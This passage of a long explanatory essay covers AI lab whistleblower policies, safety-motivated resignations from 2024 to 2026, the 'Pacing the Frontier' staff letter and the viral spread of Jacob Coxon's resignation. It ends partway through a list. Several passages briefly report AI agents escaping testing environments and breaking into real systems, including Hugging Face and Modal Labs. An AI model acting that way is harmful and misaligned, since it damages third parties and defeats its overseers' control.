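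Google did not immediately comment, according to Dataconomy (2024). Anthropic, which had no current employees among the signatories, doesn't seem to have answered the letter directly. In July 2024 it publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, according to the Future of Life Institute. The letter may have prompted this, but the uproar over OpenAI's contracts would have been reason enough.

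In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. Transformer links this to separate allegations that July about staff agreements and regulators. The letter probably contributed to the changes at both companies, but nobody has shown how much.

### What the labs have granted since

Two outside groups have examined the labs' policies in detail. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, using published documents and the companies' own survey answers up to June 2026. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, reviewed OpenAI's revised policy in January 2026.

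Neither is neutral. AIWI campaigns for labs to publish these policies, and its founder, Karl Koch, co-wrote the article with Sayidali. Russell sat on the panel that graded the companies for the institute. Both groups want stronger protection for staff, so their praise is probably more informative than their criticism.

The table sets the four principles against the position in the first half of 2026.

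| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreements against criticism | Mostly granted; mutual agreements remain | Granted in July 2024 | Unclear; no published policy |
| Anonymous reporting route | Partly; a hotline that the company runs | Partly; covers breaches of its safety policy | Unclear; internal channels only partly described |
| Culture of open criticism | Partly; free to approach authorities, restricted in public | Mostly; no publicly known retaliation since mid-2025 | Disputed; a former engineer alleges unfair dismissal |
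| No retaliation for going public as a last resort | Not granted, beyond what European law requires | No published protection | Credited on the basis of survey answers, not published |

The institute's average scores were 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Meta and 1.0 for xAI. The top three are effectively tied. Google's score is the least reliable because the company has no public whistleblowing policy, so the institute relied largely on what Google had told it.

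OpenAI told the institute in 2026 that mutual agreements were still its only exception on non-disparagement. Meta used an ordinary non-disparagement clause to obtain an emergency arbitration ruling against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook. The ruling bars her from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach. She wasn't warning about frontier models, but a safety researcher who had signed similar terms could face the same treatment.

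OpenAI's anonymous reporting channel has improved. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the company had expanded its policy from three pages to 13 and at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. A compliance team now manages the hotline. This responds to an earlier complaint that OpenAI's lawyers, whose job is to defend the company, had too much control of the process. Staff can exchange messages with that team without revealing who they are, and OpenAI says it can't use metadata to identify them. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting. That looks like an error, since the policy describes it and AIWI credited even the 2024 version with it.

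A bigger problem is how OpenAI handles a report after it is made. When someone escalates an AI safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, the team may conclude that this is a business or policy decision and take no further action. It can also refer the concern to senior leadership or the board's safety committee. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation.

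This could catch a danger that executives hadn't heard about. It helps much less when an employee thinks well-informed executives are making a terrible choice, as most of the people in this history have described. AIWI found no way to appeal. It welcomed OpenAI's new deadlines of two business days to acknowledge a report and 30 days to give an update, but the policy sets these for reports of misconduct. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises only to tell the person who raised them when the review is over.

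Anthropic took longer to publish a policy. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged it to be as open as OpenAI, and Anthropic released a policy around the end of that year. It covers breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's precautions against catastrophic risks. AIWI notes that separate, unpublished policies deal with other misconduct. Staff can report anonymously through software from an outside supplier. The institute gave Anthropic full marks for that but zero on whether it has a separate route for complaints about senior executives.

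Tying the channel to one document also excludes concerns about the document itself. In 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development, a change that the institute's reviewers criticised. An employee who considered the weaker commitment dangerous would seem to have nothing to report under this policy, because the company would be complying with it.

Google's Code of Conduct lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. Its parent company, Alphabet, did not respond when Transformer asked whether it would publish a whistleblowing policy for AI. None of the three labs publishes figures on how many reports it receives or what happens to them, so outsiders can't tell whether the channels work, and employees have little basis for judging whether a report will achieve anything.

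A culture of open criticism is harder to assess than a written policy. OpenAI promises that staff may go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first. In the same document, it lists leaks to the media as misconduct and asks staff to remember that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That reminder is sensible, but it probably makes nervous employees less likely to speak up.

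In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned feature for erotic conversations in ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove whether such a dismissal is retaliation. An AI engineer at Google DeepMind has told a British employment tribunal that the company unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account. The Future of Life Institute found no publicly reported retaliation at Anthropic since the summer of 2025. That is weak evidence on its own, since people can suffer retaliation without reporting it, but Anthropic's co-founders later signed the staff letter of July 2026, which is consistent with a lack of retaliation there.

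The labs have conceded least on public disclosure. The institute asked companies whether they protect staff who go to outsiders, including journalists and civil-society groups, when internal channels fail. OpenAI answered "full", but its note mentions only government agencies. Its policy also protects reports to authorities, but only the European appendix mentions that the law may protect disclosure to the media. Under European law, an OpenAI researcher in Ireland might therefore be able to take a concern to a newspaper when a colleague in San Francisco could not. Outside Europe, OpenAI says that staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Anthropic scored zero on this question. Google scored ten, but its staff would have to rely on a promise that the public can't read.

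Even the published promises may not be enforceable. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason, and AIWI warns that an internal policy usually creates no legal rights of its own. It also cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people report internally first and would dominate the figures anyway, so this doesn't prove that internal reporting is riskier. Still, an employee who follows the sequence the signatories offered starts with the company, where legal protection can be weakest. AIWI advises anyone with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before reporting it.

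## What became of the warnings between late 2024 and summer 2026?

Most of the warnings changed little at the companies. Between October 2024 and June 2026, six people left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind and publicly explained why. Their reasons differed more than the headlines suggested. One thought nobody was ready for AGI, another objected to advertising in ChatGPT, and a third resigned over a military contract. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed a joint letter, and two of the companies endorsed it.

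### Readiness and racing at OpenAI

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, left the company in October 2024 after more than six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He thought OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree, though the statement sounds like an accusation out of context. He pointed out that a company can be unready today and still be on course to be ready in time, but he did not say whether OpenAI was on course.

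His own reasons for leaving were milder. He wanted to publish more freely than OpenAI's review process allowed, although he had helped write the rules and thought some limits reasonable. He also wanted to be less biased and to be taken more seriously, since people often dismiss claims of urgency from inside the industry as hype. He still advised most people who could work at OpenAI to do so.

Brundage had already told OpenAI's executives and board what gaps he saw in the company's preparations. He didn't publish that assessment, which would have been the most useful thing he could have given outsiders.

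OpenAI split up Brundage's AGI Readiness team as he left. The team's economists moved under the company's new chief economist, and some of its projects went to the Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI later also closed. Obsolete's *End of an Era* treated his exit as a sign that the old OpenAI was dead. That is a fair reading of what happened to the teams, but not of Brundage's essay, which called OpenAI an exciting place to work and welcomed recent additions to its board.

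Rosie Campbell left soon afterwards, citing Brundage's departure and the closure of the team. In her farewell message she thanked OpenAI for supporting research that others neglected, and she did not allege that any model was dangerous.

Steven Adler, who had led safety research at OpenAI, including tests for dangerous abilities, said in January 2025 that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. Fortune (2025) quotes him wondering whether humanity would survive until his retirement. He argued that no lab had a solution to alignment, and that the faster the labs raced, the less likely anyone was to find one in time.

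The first half of Adler's argument was not new, because OpenAI had admitted as much in 2023. The second half is more debatable, because racing leaves less time for alignment research but also produces better models, which can help with that research (the idea behind Superalignment). His argument holds only if the lost time matters more than the better models, and he disclosed nothing from inside OpenAI that would help anyone judge whether it does.

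He had quit in mid-November. BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'* notes that he went public on the Monday that news about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of cheap and capable models, sank the stock market. The timing gave him a vivid example of a race, but the DeepSeek news also competed with his warning for readers' attention. Because his complaint was about the whole industry, no particular company had to answer it.

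### One week in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma posted his resignation letter on X on 9 February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same day and explained why in The New York Times that week.

Sharma had led Anthropic's safeguards research team since it was formed in early 2025. According to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he had studied why chatbots flatter their users, developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and written one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). He was therefore well placed to comment specifically on Anthropic's precautions.

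The Anthropic safety researcher who quit wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, including AI. His only apparent criticism of Anthropic was that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The American Bazaar took this as a hint that the company behaved differently in private from how it talked in public. That may be right, but he gave no example, and the line could equally describe a launch decision, a budget or his own conduct. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that he was proud of his work at Anthropic and felt he had achieved what he wanted.

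The letter had four footnotes and ended with a poem, and Sharma planned to study poetry. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked all this. I think the mockery was unkind but the complaint about vagueness was fair, because readers learned that a senior safety researcher was troubled, but the letter made no charge that Anthropic could rebut.

Hitzig's complaint was much easier to follow. After two years helping to shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, she resigned over its introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she didn't object to advertising itself, since models are expensive to run. She worried that an advertising business built on what users had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs could manipulate them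 in ways nobody yet understands well. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* emphasises that she didn't expect OpenAI to keep to its own rules once it had a financial motive to break them.

Anyone could see the advertisements, so she needed no secret documents. Her prediction about OpenAI's future behaviour doesn't depend on AI becoming smarter than people, and outsiders can check it as the advertising business grows. Her essay's title compared OpenAI's mistakes to Facebook's. Nobody seems to have traced any change in OpenAI's advertising to her resignation.

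### Alex Turner and Google's Pentagon contract

Of the six, Alex Turner gave the fullest account. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes the months he spent trying to change the company's mind before he left on 9 June 2026.

Turner began in January by objecting to Google's sales of cloud services to the US Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had killed two people that month. In February the Pentagon pressed AI companies to permit "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, to keep its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. Turner set out to stop Google from agreeing to the Pentagon's demand.

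In the longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) writes that he expected Google to ignore a hundred engineers quitting, but not a threat from one irreplaceable person. He therefore built his plan around Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a 2018 pledge neither to take part in nor to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to fight the deal. Dean did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, a notable step for an executive at a rival company.

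Turner also wrote a 25-page alternative to the Pentagon's terms. It required human control over each use of force and banned using AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who weren't already under investigation. A seven-person review body would advise on contracts, and Google would have to tell its AI staff each year if it had overruled that body. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received their assessment.

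In late April, reports came out that Google had signed the contract, which included a statement that the military should not use the AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Turner considers the restriction non-binding. Google also has no veto, so it is hard to see how the company could enforce it.

Readers can check much of this, because Turner published a generic version of his proposal and some of his own messages, and the contract terms come from press reports. He quotes no private conversations without permission, and he warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of them. He says his belief that Dean never threatened to leave is a guess based on how weak the final terms were.

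The campaign may have had some effect before it failed. The New York Times, in a passage Turner quotes, reported that the court brief made some Pentagon officials more worried that Google might back out later. Google had also withdrawn from a $100 million drone-swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review. But it signed the classified contract, and Turner concluded that society can't rely on principled people inside companies and will eventually need legislation.

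He hadn't joined another AI company and was unemployed when he wrote. By his own theory, leaving could not influence Google, so he had little to gain from it except a clear conscience and the freedom to tell the story. His departure is therefore a strong sign of sincerity.

### Was it an exodus?

Press accounts grouped together different kinds of departures. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* linked Brundage's exit to that of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had left a month earlier without publicly complaining about safety. Fortune (2024) covered Brundage alongside Suchir Balaji, a researcher whose dispute with OpenAI was over copyright. Global News put Sharma in a "wave of departures over safety risks and ethical dilemmas", a category that could include almost anyone who leaves an AI company unhappy.

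Turner's case shows how the error can happen. In September, NDTV (2026) reported that he had argued in his post about leaving that the risks of increasingly capable AI might be greater than people acknowledged. His published accounts of leaving, however, are about weapons, surveillance and broken promises. He does believe the risk of extinction is serious, and said so that month when he backed Jacob Coxon, adding that preventing it had been his day job. But he stayed in that job until Google signed a military contract, so a count of resignations over extinction risk should leave him out.

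Many others left without any such grievance. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the architecture behind modern language models, moved from Google DeepMind to OpenAI the same month Turner left. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, announced a move to Anthropic two days after Shazeer's news. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes these moves as part of a war for talent. When Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive that August amid a wider upheaval, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) attributed it to the problems listed in its title rather than to the Pentagon.

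"Exodus" is a reasonable word for the departures of OpenAI's safety and policy staff in 2024, when people left related teams that the company was breaking up, but it is misleading for 2026. Still, Sharma, Hitzig and Turner all doubt that a company will keep its commitments under financial or government pressure. A person can share that doubt without thinking that AI will kill everyone, and without objecting to the company's written safety policies.

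### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing labs published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

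The text is three paragraphs long. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reprints it in full. The signatories' argument runs as follows:

1. The leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and this could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results.
2. Society may therefore need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, but competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.
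3. The technical and governance tools for slowing everyone down together don't exist yet.

They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down now.

The number of signatories grew quickly from 1,134 at launch, the figure given in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) gave 1,273 on 30 July, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*.

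Several signatories run the companies or their research. Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did Jan Leike, who is now at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, along with Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Altman isn't among the prominent OpenAI names Mowshowitz lists. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed.

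Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, compared the first evening's signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI division. The percentages are rough and understate support among researchers, since the staff totals include many people who don't work on building models. A large majority of employees had not signed, for whatever reason.

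The "right to warn" letter of 2024 was a very different document, as the table shows. The 2026 count of anonymous signatures comes from a launch-day copy of the site's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

| | "Right to warn", June 2024 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories at launch | 13 | 1,134 |
| Anonymous | 6 (46%) | 267 (24%) |
| Addressed to | The labs | The US government |
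| Demand | Protection for staff who speak about risk | Tools for slowing AI development, if needed |
| Company endorsement | None | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Risk to a named signatory | Substantial, especially for current staff | Small, at least where the employer agreed |

Neel Nanda, the only current employee to sign the 2024 letter by name, signed again in 2026 and said he was glad to see a consensus across the labs.

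### Whether endorsement strengthens a staff letter

The breadth of support came partly from careful wording. Mowshowitz, who admires the statement, praises the choice of "pace" over "pause" and accepts that the dangers were left ambiguous on purpose. The comments signatories attached show how much their views differed. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was not in favour of stopping. Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

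Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superhuman AI likely to kill everyone, thought the statement was progress but understated the danger. If engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a statement about it with the benefits to commuters. He assumes that the experts' estimates can be taken at face value, which many of the statement's readers would dispute. But his objection to the tone is hard to answer for anyone who accepts those estimates, as many signatories do.

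Company endorsement helps the signatories get what they asked for. A government is more likely to work on pacing if the firms it would have to deal with say they want it, and a company can't easily dismiss a concern in a statement its own chief scientist signed. One reader who sometimes talks to policymakers commented beneath Mowshowitz's article that public signals like this one give policymakers cover to act. OpenAI also said publicly that it believes the world may at some point need to slow frontier model development, and others can quote that back to it.

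The statement is weaker as a warning, though. Signing a document that the chief executive has also signed takes little courage, so each signature is weaker evidence of how strongly the person feels. The signatories also asked nothing of the companies, which therefore had nothing to give up immediately. Another commenter on the same article argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return in 2023. In this case management had already agreed, and the people who needed persuading were in Washington.

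The companies' endorsement also adds to the suspicion that they want rules that would hold back their competitors, or are advertising how powerful their products are. Robert O'Callahan, who signed, responds to this in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He believes that everyone he knows on the list is sincere, and suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because the alternative is disturbing. He is probably right about his colleagues, but a company could still support the statement for commercial reasons.

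It is harder to tell why 267 signatories withheld their names at launch, because the list doesn't give reasons. Some may have worked at Google or Meta, which had not endorsed the statement, and some may have signed before they knew what their employer would do. Others may have wanted to hide their names from strangers online rather than from their managers. Almost a quarter of the signatories preferred not to be identified, even though the list included chief executives and chief scientists.

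## Why did one resignation in September 2026 reach the general public?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026, six weeks after the staff letter, and his thread about it on X drew more than 100 million views overnight. More senior people had said similar things to much smaller audiences. His warning spread further partly because AI agents had broken out of tests that summer, which made the danger easier to picture. Coxon also made an unusually blunt claim, and people still working at Anthropic confirmed it the same evening. He had arranged some of the publicity, but others had done the same for their warnings and reached far fewer people, and luck probably mattered a good deal.

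### The first week

The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive at 7:46 pm Eastern time on the Tuesday, before Coxon posted his thread at 8:04 pm, according to a partisan newsletter, Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*.

In a thread of seven posts, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports him saying that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but thought they must build it first because no rival would be as responsible. His most quoted line was that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives who sound measured in the press admit in private to being afraid. He suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making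 models more capable.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes later that Coxon was correct. Axios quoted the reply in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Hubinger personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they were. Their colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

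Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% unless there is stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). The newspaper attaches the same condition to Hubinger's figure, but Hubinger's post does not include it.

On Wednesday Coxon gave interviews to Axios, CNN, CBS and Bret Baier of Fox News. In Axios's *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said he had quit after four months at Anthropic, two months before his shares would have vested. By Thursday the singer Sheryl Crow had urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) writes that a friend on a local arts desk asked her in a group chat what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse". It was the first time an AI warning had reached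 that chat. On Sunday Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

Critics dispute how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) relays one commentator's claim, based on a photograph from a July conference, that he had been there for under two months. He would have had no vested shares either way. A shorter stay would mean he saw less of the company he was criticising, though he had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI, which he joined in 2023.

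### What a view counts

Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote for the Associated Press that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. This counts each view as a different person. X counts a view roughly whenever it shows a post to a logged-in user, even if the user scrolls past without reading it, and the same user can be counted more than once. Lichtenberg makes a similar mistake by counting the views as 100 million accounts.

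The post on X had fewer viewers than views, and nobody outside the company knows how many fewer. The view count also leaves out everyone who heard about the resignation from television, a newspaper or a friend. It doesn't show whether viewers read the other six posts or believed any of them.

The figures are more useful as a record of how fast the post spread. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), gives the most exact figure, from the Sunday, and Understanding AI gives the highest, from the week after.

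| When | Views of Coxon's post | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overnight, 8 to 9 September | More than 100 million | Huamani |
| Wednesday 9 September | Over 115 million | Axios |
| 24 hours after posting | More than 123 million | Amuse on X |
| Thursday 10 September, afternoon | Over 150 million | Forlini |
| Sunday 13 September, morning | 169 million | paddo |
| The following week | Over 170 million | Understanding AI |

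The counts from separate outlets are consistent with each other. About 70% of the eventual total came in the first day, so anything that became known later can't explain most of it.

Jan Leike's resignation thread in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's letter in February 2026 drew about 1 million, according to Lichtenberg. Coxon's post got about 28 times as many views as Leike's and 170 times as many as Sharma's. The gap with Sharma's letter is smaller in reposts. His letter had about 5,000 in its first 48 hours, and Coxon's post had 164,000 by the Sunday, or 33 times as many. About one view in 200 led to a repost for Sharma but only one in 1,000 for Coxon, presumably because far more of the people who saw Coxon's post came across it by chance. X may also have changed how it ranks posts since 2024, but neither that nor the smaller gap in reposts comes close to removing the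 difference.

For comparison, Coxon's 13 November post about a slide from Anthropic's investor presentation passed 1 million views, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026). The table compares the main cases on the features people have used to explain the September resignation's reach.

| Warning | Views | After the summer's break-ins? | Serving staff publicly agreed? | Blunt claim about death? | Arranged publicity? |
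| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | No | No | No | None known |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million | No | No | No | None known |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | No comparable count | Yes | Yes, over 1,100 signed | No | Yes |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Over 170 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coxon, November 2026 | Over 1 million | Yes | No | No | None known |

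Only the September thread had all the features. This comparison can show that a feature wasn't enough by itself, but it can't show how much each one contributed, because only one resignation reached the general public.

### Escaped agents and data centres

If the resignation reached the general public because the audience had changed, the same words would have drawn little attention a year earlier, and other warnings from the same months should have reached the public too.

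By the time Coxon resigned, the public had heard a lot about AI systems getting out of control. Before that summer, people warning about loss of control had to ask the public to imagine it. Then OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems, including those of Hugging Face. In the week Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident of its own, in which Claude had broken into real systems during a cybersecurity test that was connected to the internet by mistake. Forlini points out that these were tangible examples of AI doing things that would be crimes if a person did them.

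Other news that week was also worrying. OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, had just said that AI was entering a frightening phase. On the day of the resignation, OpenAI briefed reporters about a mathematical breakthrough and, according to Nolan, mentioned that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. AI researcher Nathan Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and argues that the events of 2026 had dried the ground out (*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, 2026). Coxon gave a similar explanation, telling WIRED that it was "basically a question of timing" and pointing to the escapes, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*.

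The other change was the backlash against data centres, the buildings full of chips that train and run AI models. Lichtenberg emphasises this change most. Data centres weren't a political issue when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, and organised opposition barely existed when Leike left OpenAI. Three sets of polling and tracking data show public opinion moving from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. In the first quarter of that year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described AI's effect on electricity bills and jobs as a central issue in November's midterm elections.

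The earlier cases fit this explanation less well. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, yet got about a sixth as many views as Leike had when hardly anyone was campaigning against data centres. The July letter fits even less well. It had 1,100 signatories and came out when the backlash was well under way, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked a second company. The letter made the news and persuaded two companies, but country singers didn't post about it.

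Of the two changes, the break-ins probably mattered more, because they bear directly on what Coxon said. Someone angry about an electricity bill has a reason to dislike AI companies but no new reason to think that AI will kill them. That dislike may still have made people more willing to believe the worst of the companies, and it gave politicians a reason to join in.

### Colleagues who agreed in public

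paddo argues that the reach came from the replies and hardly at all from the message. Earlier resigners had met silence from inside the building. This time the head of alignment science agreed and attached a number.

The comparison with 2024 supports him. Leike's backers stayed anonymous or, like Gretchen Krueger, had also quit, so readers could treat the dispute as a quarrel between a company and its former staff. They couldn't do that with Hubinger, because he was staying at his company.

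Coxon's main claim was also one that a colleague could confirm, because it was about what AI researchers believe, and any of them could say whether it was true of themselves. Sharma's letter contained no specific charge to confirm, and Leike's charge concerned budgets that few people had seen. Axios called the warnings impossible to validate, which is right about the danger, but Hubinger was able to confirm the belief.

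Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people who have kept an opinion private find that others share it and start to voice it. That fits the speed of the replies, but the opinion wasn't much of a secret. More than 1,300 lab employees had signed the July letter, and Amodei had published his 25% estimate of disaster the year before. Nolan also cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. The new element was a serving research leader saying it without softening.

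Paddo's account is hard to confirm because nobody seems to have published the view count at 9:27 pm, when Hubinger replied, and he may have replied because the thread was already spreading widely. His effect on the press is clearer. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported his agreement six hours after he posted it, and Axios opened its story with three Anthropic researchers going public. An editor could run that as a story about Anthropic, while a 27-year-old's resignation alone would have been easier to pass over.

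Support from colleagues doesn't explain much of the public attention when the claim is mild. The July letter had more senior signatories than Hubinger's, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, but it only asked for better tools.

### The equity he gave up

Giving up Anthropic shares just before the company goes public is a financial sacrifice that anyone can recognize as a sign of sincerity. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If the sacrifice explains why news of the resignation spread, the public would have needed to hear about it early, and people who gave up more when they resigned should have reached larger audiences.

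Giving up equity or leaving without another job doesn't explain why Coxon's resignation reached the general public. Coxon's post already had over 115 million views when Axios broke the news of the lost equity on the Wednesday. Daniel Kokotajlo arguably risked more in 2024, since his equity had already vested and Coxon's hadn't. He became well known among people who follow AI but remained little known outside that group. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind without another job and got a fraction of the attention.

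Forlini thought that by giving up his shares, Coxon had protected himself from the familiar charge that talk of extinction is a form of advertising, and Coxon made the same point.

Coxon was open to criticism because he had kept his OpenAI shares. At Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked him why. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* takes its title from his answer, and Coxon agreed that the shares were "blood money". A few days later he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard. He has not disclosed how much they are worth. The September thread had spread long before this exchange, which therefore bears on his credibility but does not help explain why his resignation reached the public.

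### A claim anyone could repeat

Leike wrote that safety culture had lost out to products, which means most to people who know what OpenAI's safety culture was. Sharma wrote about several connected crises and added footnotes. Coxon's sentence gave the cause, the victims and a deadline, and readers could understand it without knowing about AI. Lambert thinks fear is the simplest story and that people can't look away from it.

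Several journalists also complained that the sentence came without evidence. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning sign. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing that wasn't public. Coxon also rejects the label of whistleblower and says he was repeating in public what researchers say in private, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later.

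The complaint is fair if a warning is meant to help regulators. But it doesn't seem to have slowed the post's spread, and a post full of test results might have lost most of the audience.

November looks like a test of this. The slide showed Anthropic's gains in pretraining efficiency since July 2024 as a rising curve. Coxon read it as a sign that progress was speeding up, and called for a pause in the following year. This time he had a company document, much as his critics had asked, but he got less than a hundredth of the views he got in September. The document wasn't very good, since its vertical axis had no numbers and a footnote described the points as approximate and illustrative. Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the slide had no content, while a former Anthropic employee replied that the footnote was ordinary legal wording. Coxon was also no longer news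 by then, and people on social media had just spent several days mocking him over his OpenAI shares. So the comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that the wording mattered in September.

Earlier frightening statements had not reached the public in the same way. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had given odds of disaster, and Steven Adler had doubted that humanity would survive until his retirement, a statement about as easy to grasp as anything Coxon wrote. So a blunt claim may be necessary for this kind of reach, but it was plainly not enough on its own.

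### Was the episode orchestrated?

Many conservatives and technology investors thought the thread had spread too fast to be natural. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center made the case first, and PJ Media (2026) reprinted much of it. His points were these:

- The Journal's story appeared 18 minutes before the thread, so Coxon must have briefed the paper in advance.
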